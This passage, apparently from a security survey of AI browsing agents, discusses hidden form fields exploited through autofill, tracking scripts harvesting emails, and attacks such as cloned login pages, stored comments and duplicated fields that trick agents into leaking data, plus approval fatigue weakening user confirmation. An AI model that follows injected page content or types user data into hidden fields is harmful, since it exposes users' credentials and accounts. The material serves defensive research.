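Lin and colleagues examined the 100,000 most popular sites. Of the sites with forms that Chrome would autofill, 5.8% had hidden fields. For Firefox, the figure was 24.5%. Some sites use hidden fields to catch bots, and others may have them by mistake, so these figures don't show how many sites deliberately steal data.

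Fu and Wang repeated the experiment with 30 password managers, including those built into browsers, and 15 hiding methods. The managers filled the hidden field in 58.7% of 1,032 scenarios, and the built-in ones had not improved significantly since 2020. 1Password and Bitwarden told the researchers that thorough visibility checks could make their products slower or harder to use. *Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025), however, reports that hidden password fields stayed empty unless a user visibly interacted with them. The two results may be compatible, because Fu and Wang's tests included autofill that a user had triggered with a click.

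Tracking companies exploited this behaviour on genuine sites. Princeton CITP's *No boundaries for user identities* describes scripts that used browsers' login managers to collect email addresses on 1,110 of the million most popular sites. The browsers filled in usernames even when the login form was invisible. The sites' web addresses were correct, so checking them could not have stopped the scripts. The findings date from 2017 and 2018, and the paper says that many fixes followed but that the root causes lie in the design of the web.

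Browsing agents that read the HTML have the same problem. They can also use the older feature, browser autofill, directly. Shapira and colleagues note that it lets an agent log in without access to the password database. A framework could refuse to type into fields that fail a visibility check, but the check would have to cover the many hiding methods in Lin and colleagues' results.

### Asking the user to confirm

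Chrome's agent asks for confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages. This gives the user a chance to stop a deceived agent, but only if the request comes early enough and contains the right information.

The framework needs to ask for confirmation before the agent types in a text field, because the scripts in EIA and in Rehberger's test took the text before the agent submitted the form. INTACT's rules treat typing into another company's frame as irreversible, because that company can read the text immediately.

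The information a request should give the user differs between the three attacks. For a cloned login page, the user needs the full address and, ideally, a warning that they have never used it before. For a stored comment, the request should describe the result, such as changing the account's email address to a stranger's, and say that the user did not ask for it. For a duplicated field, the request needs to say that the field is invisible or that an outside script added it, because both the page and a request to enter the recipient's name at GameStop would look normal.

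Vague approval requests are a problem in other agent software too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that handle files. In 31 reports, the approval request did not explain what the action would do. For instance, some requests showed a routine-looking command that ran code hidden in a script. In 80 reports, some of which are also among the 31, users had turned approvals off or otherwise let actions through automatically. The researchers conclude that frequent, uninformative requests lead people to allow everything.

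*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises studies of browser warnings, which likewise show that people pay less attention to messages they see repeatedly. INTACT would interrupt 112 of Iqbal's 1,091 ordinary tasks, and 58 of those interruptions would concern a cookie or privacy dialog. If a user ran 10,000 tasks and met an attack in ten of them, then at the measured rates INTACT would request consent in about 1,000 harmless tasks and in one or two of the attacks, so the user would have little reason to read each request carefully.

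A 12-person study in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people may also fail to notice that their attention has lapsed. Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. But they also became less aware of the manipulation, because they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and the page.

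Habitual approval would weaken content masking as well. When the agent needs free text from an untrusted element, the user sees the agent's question, the original content and the proposed answer, and can edit or reject the answer. Nikolić and colleagues assume the user will not approve malicious text. If the user approves it without reading it, the injection reaches the agent.
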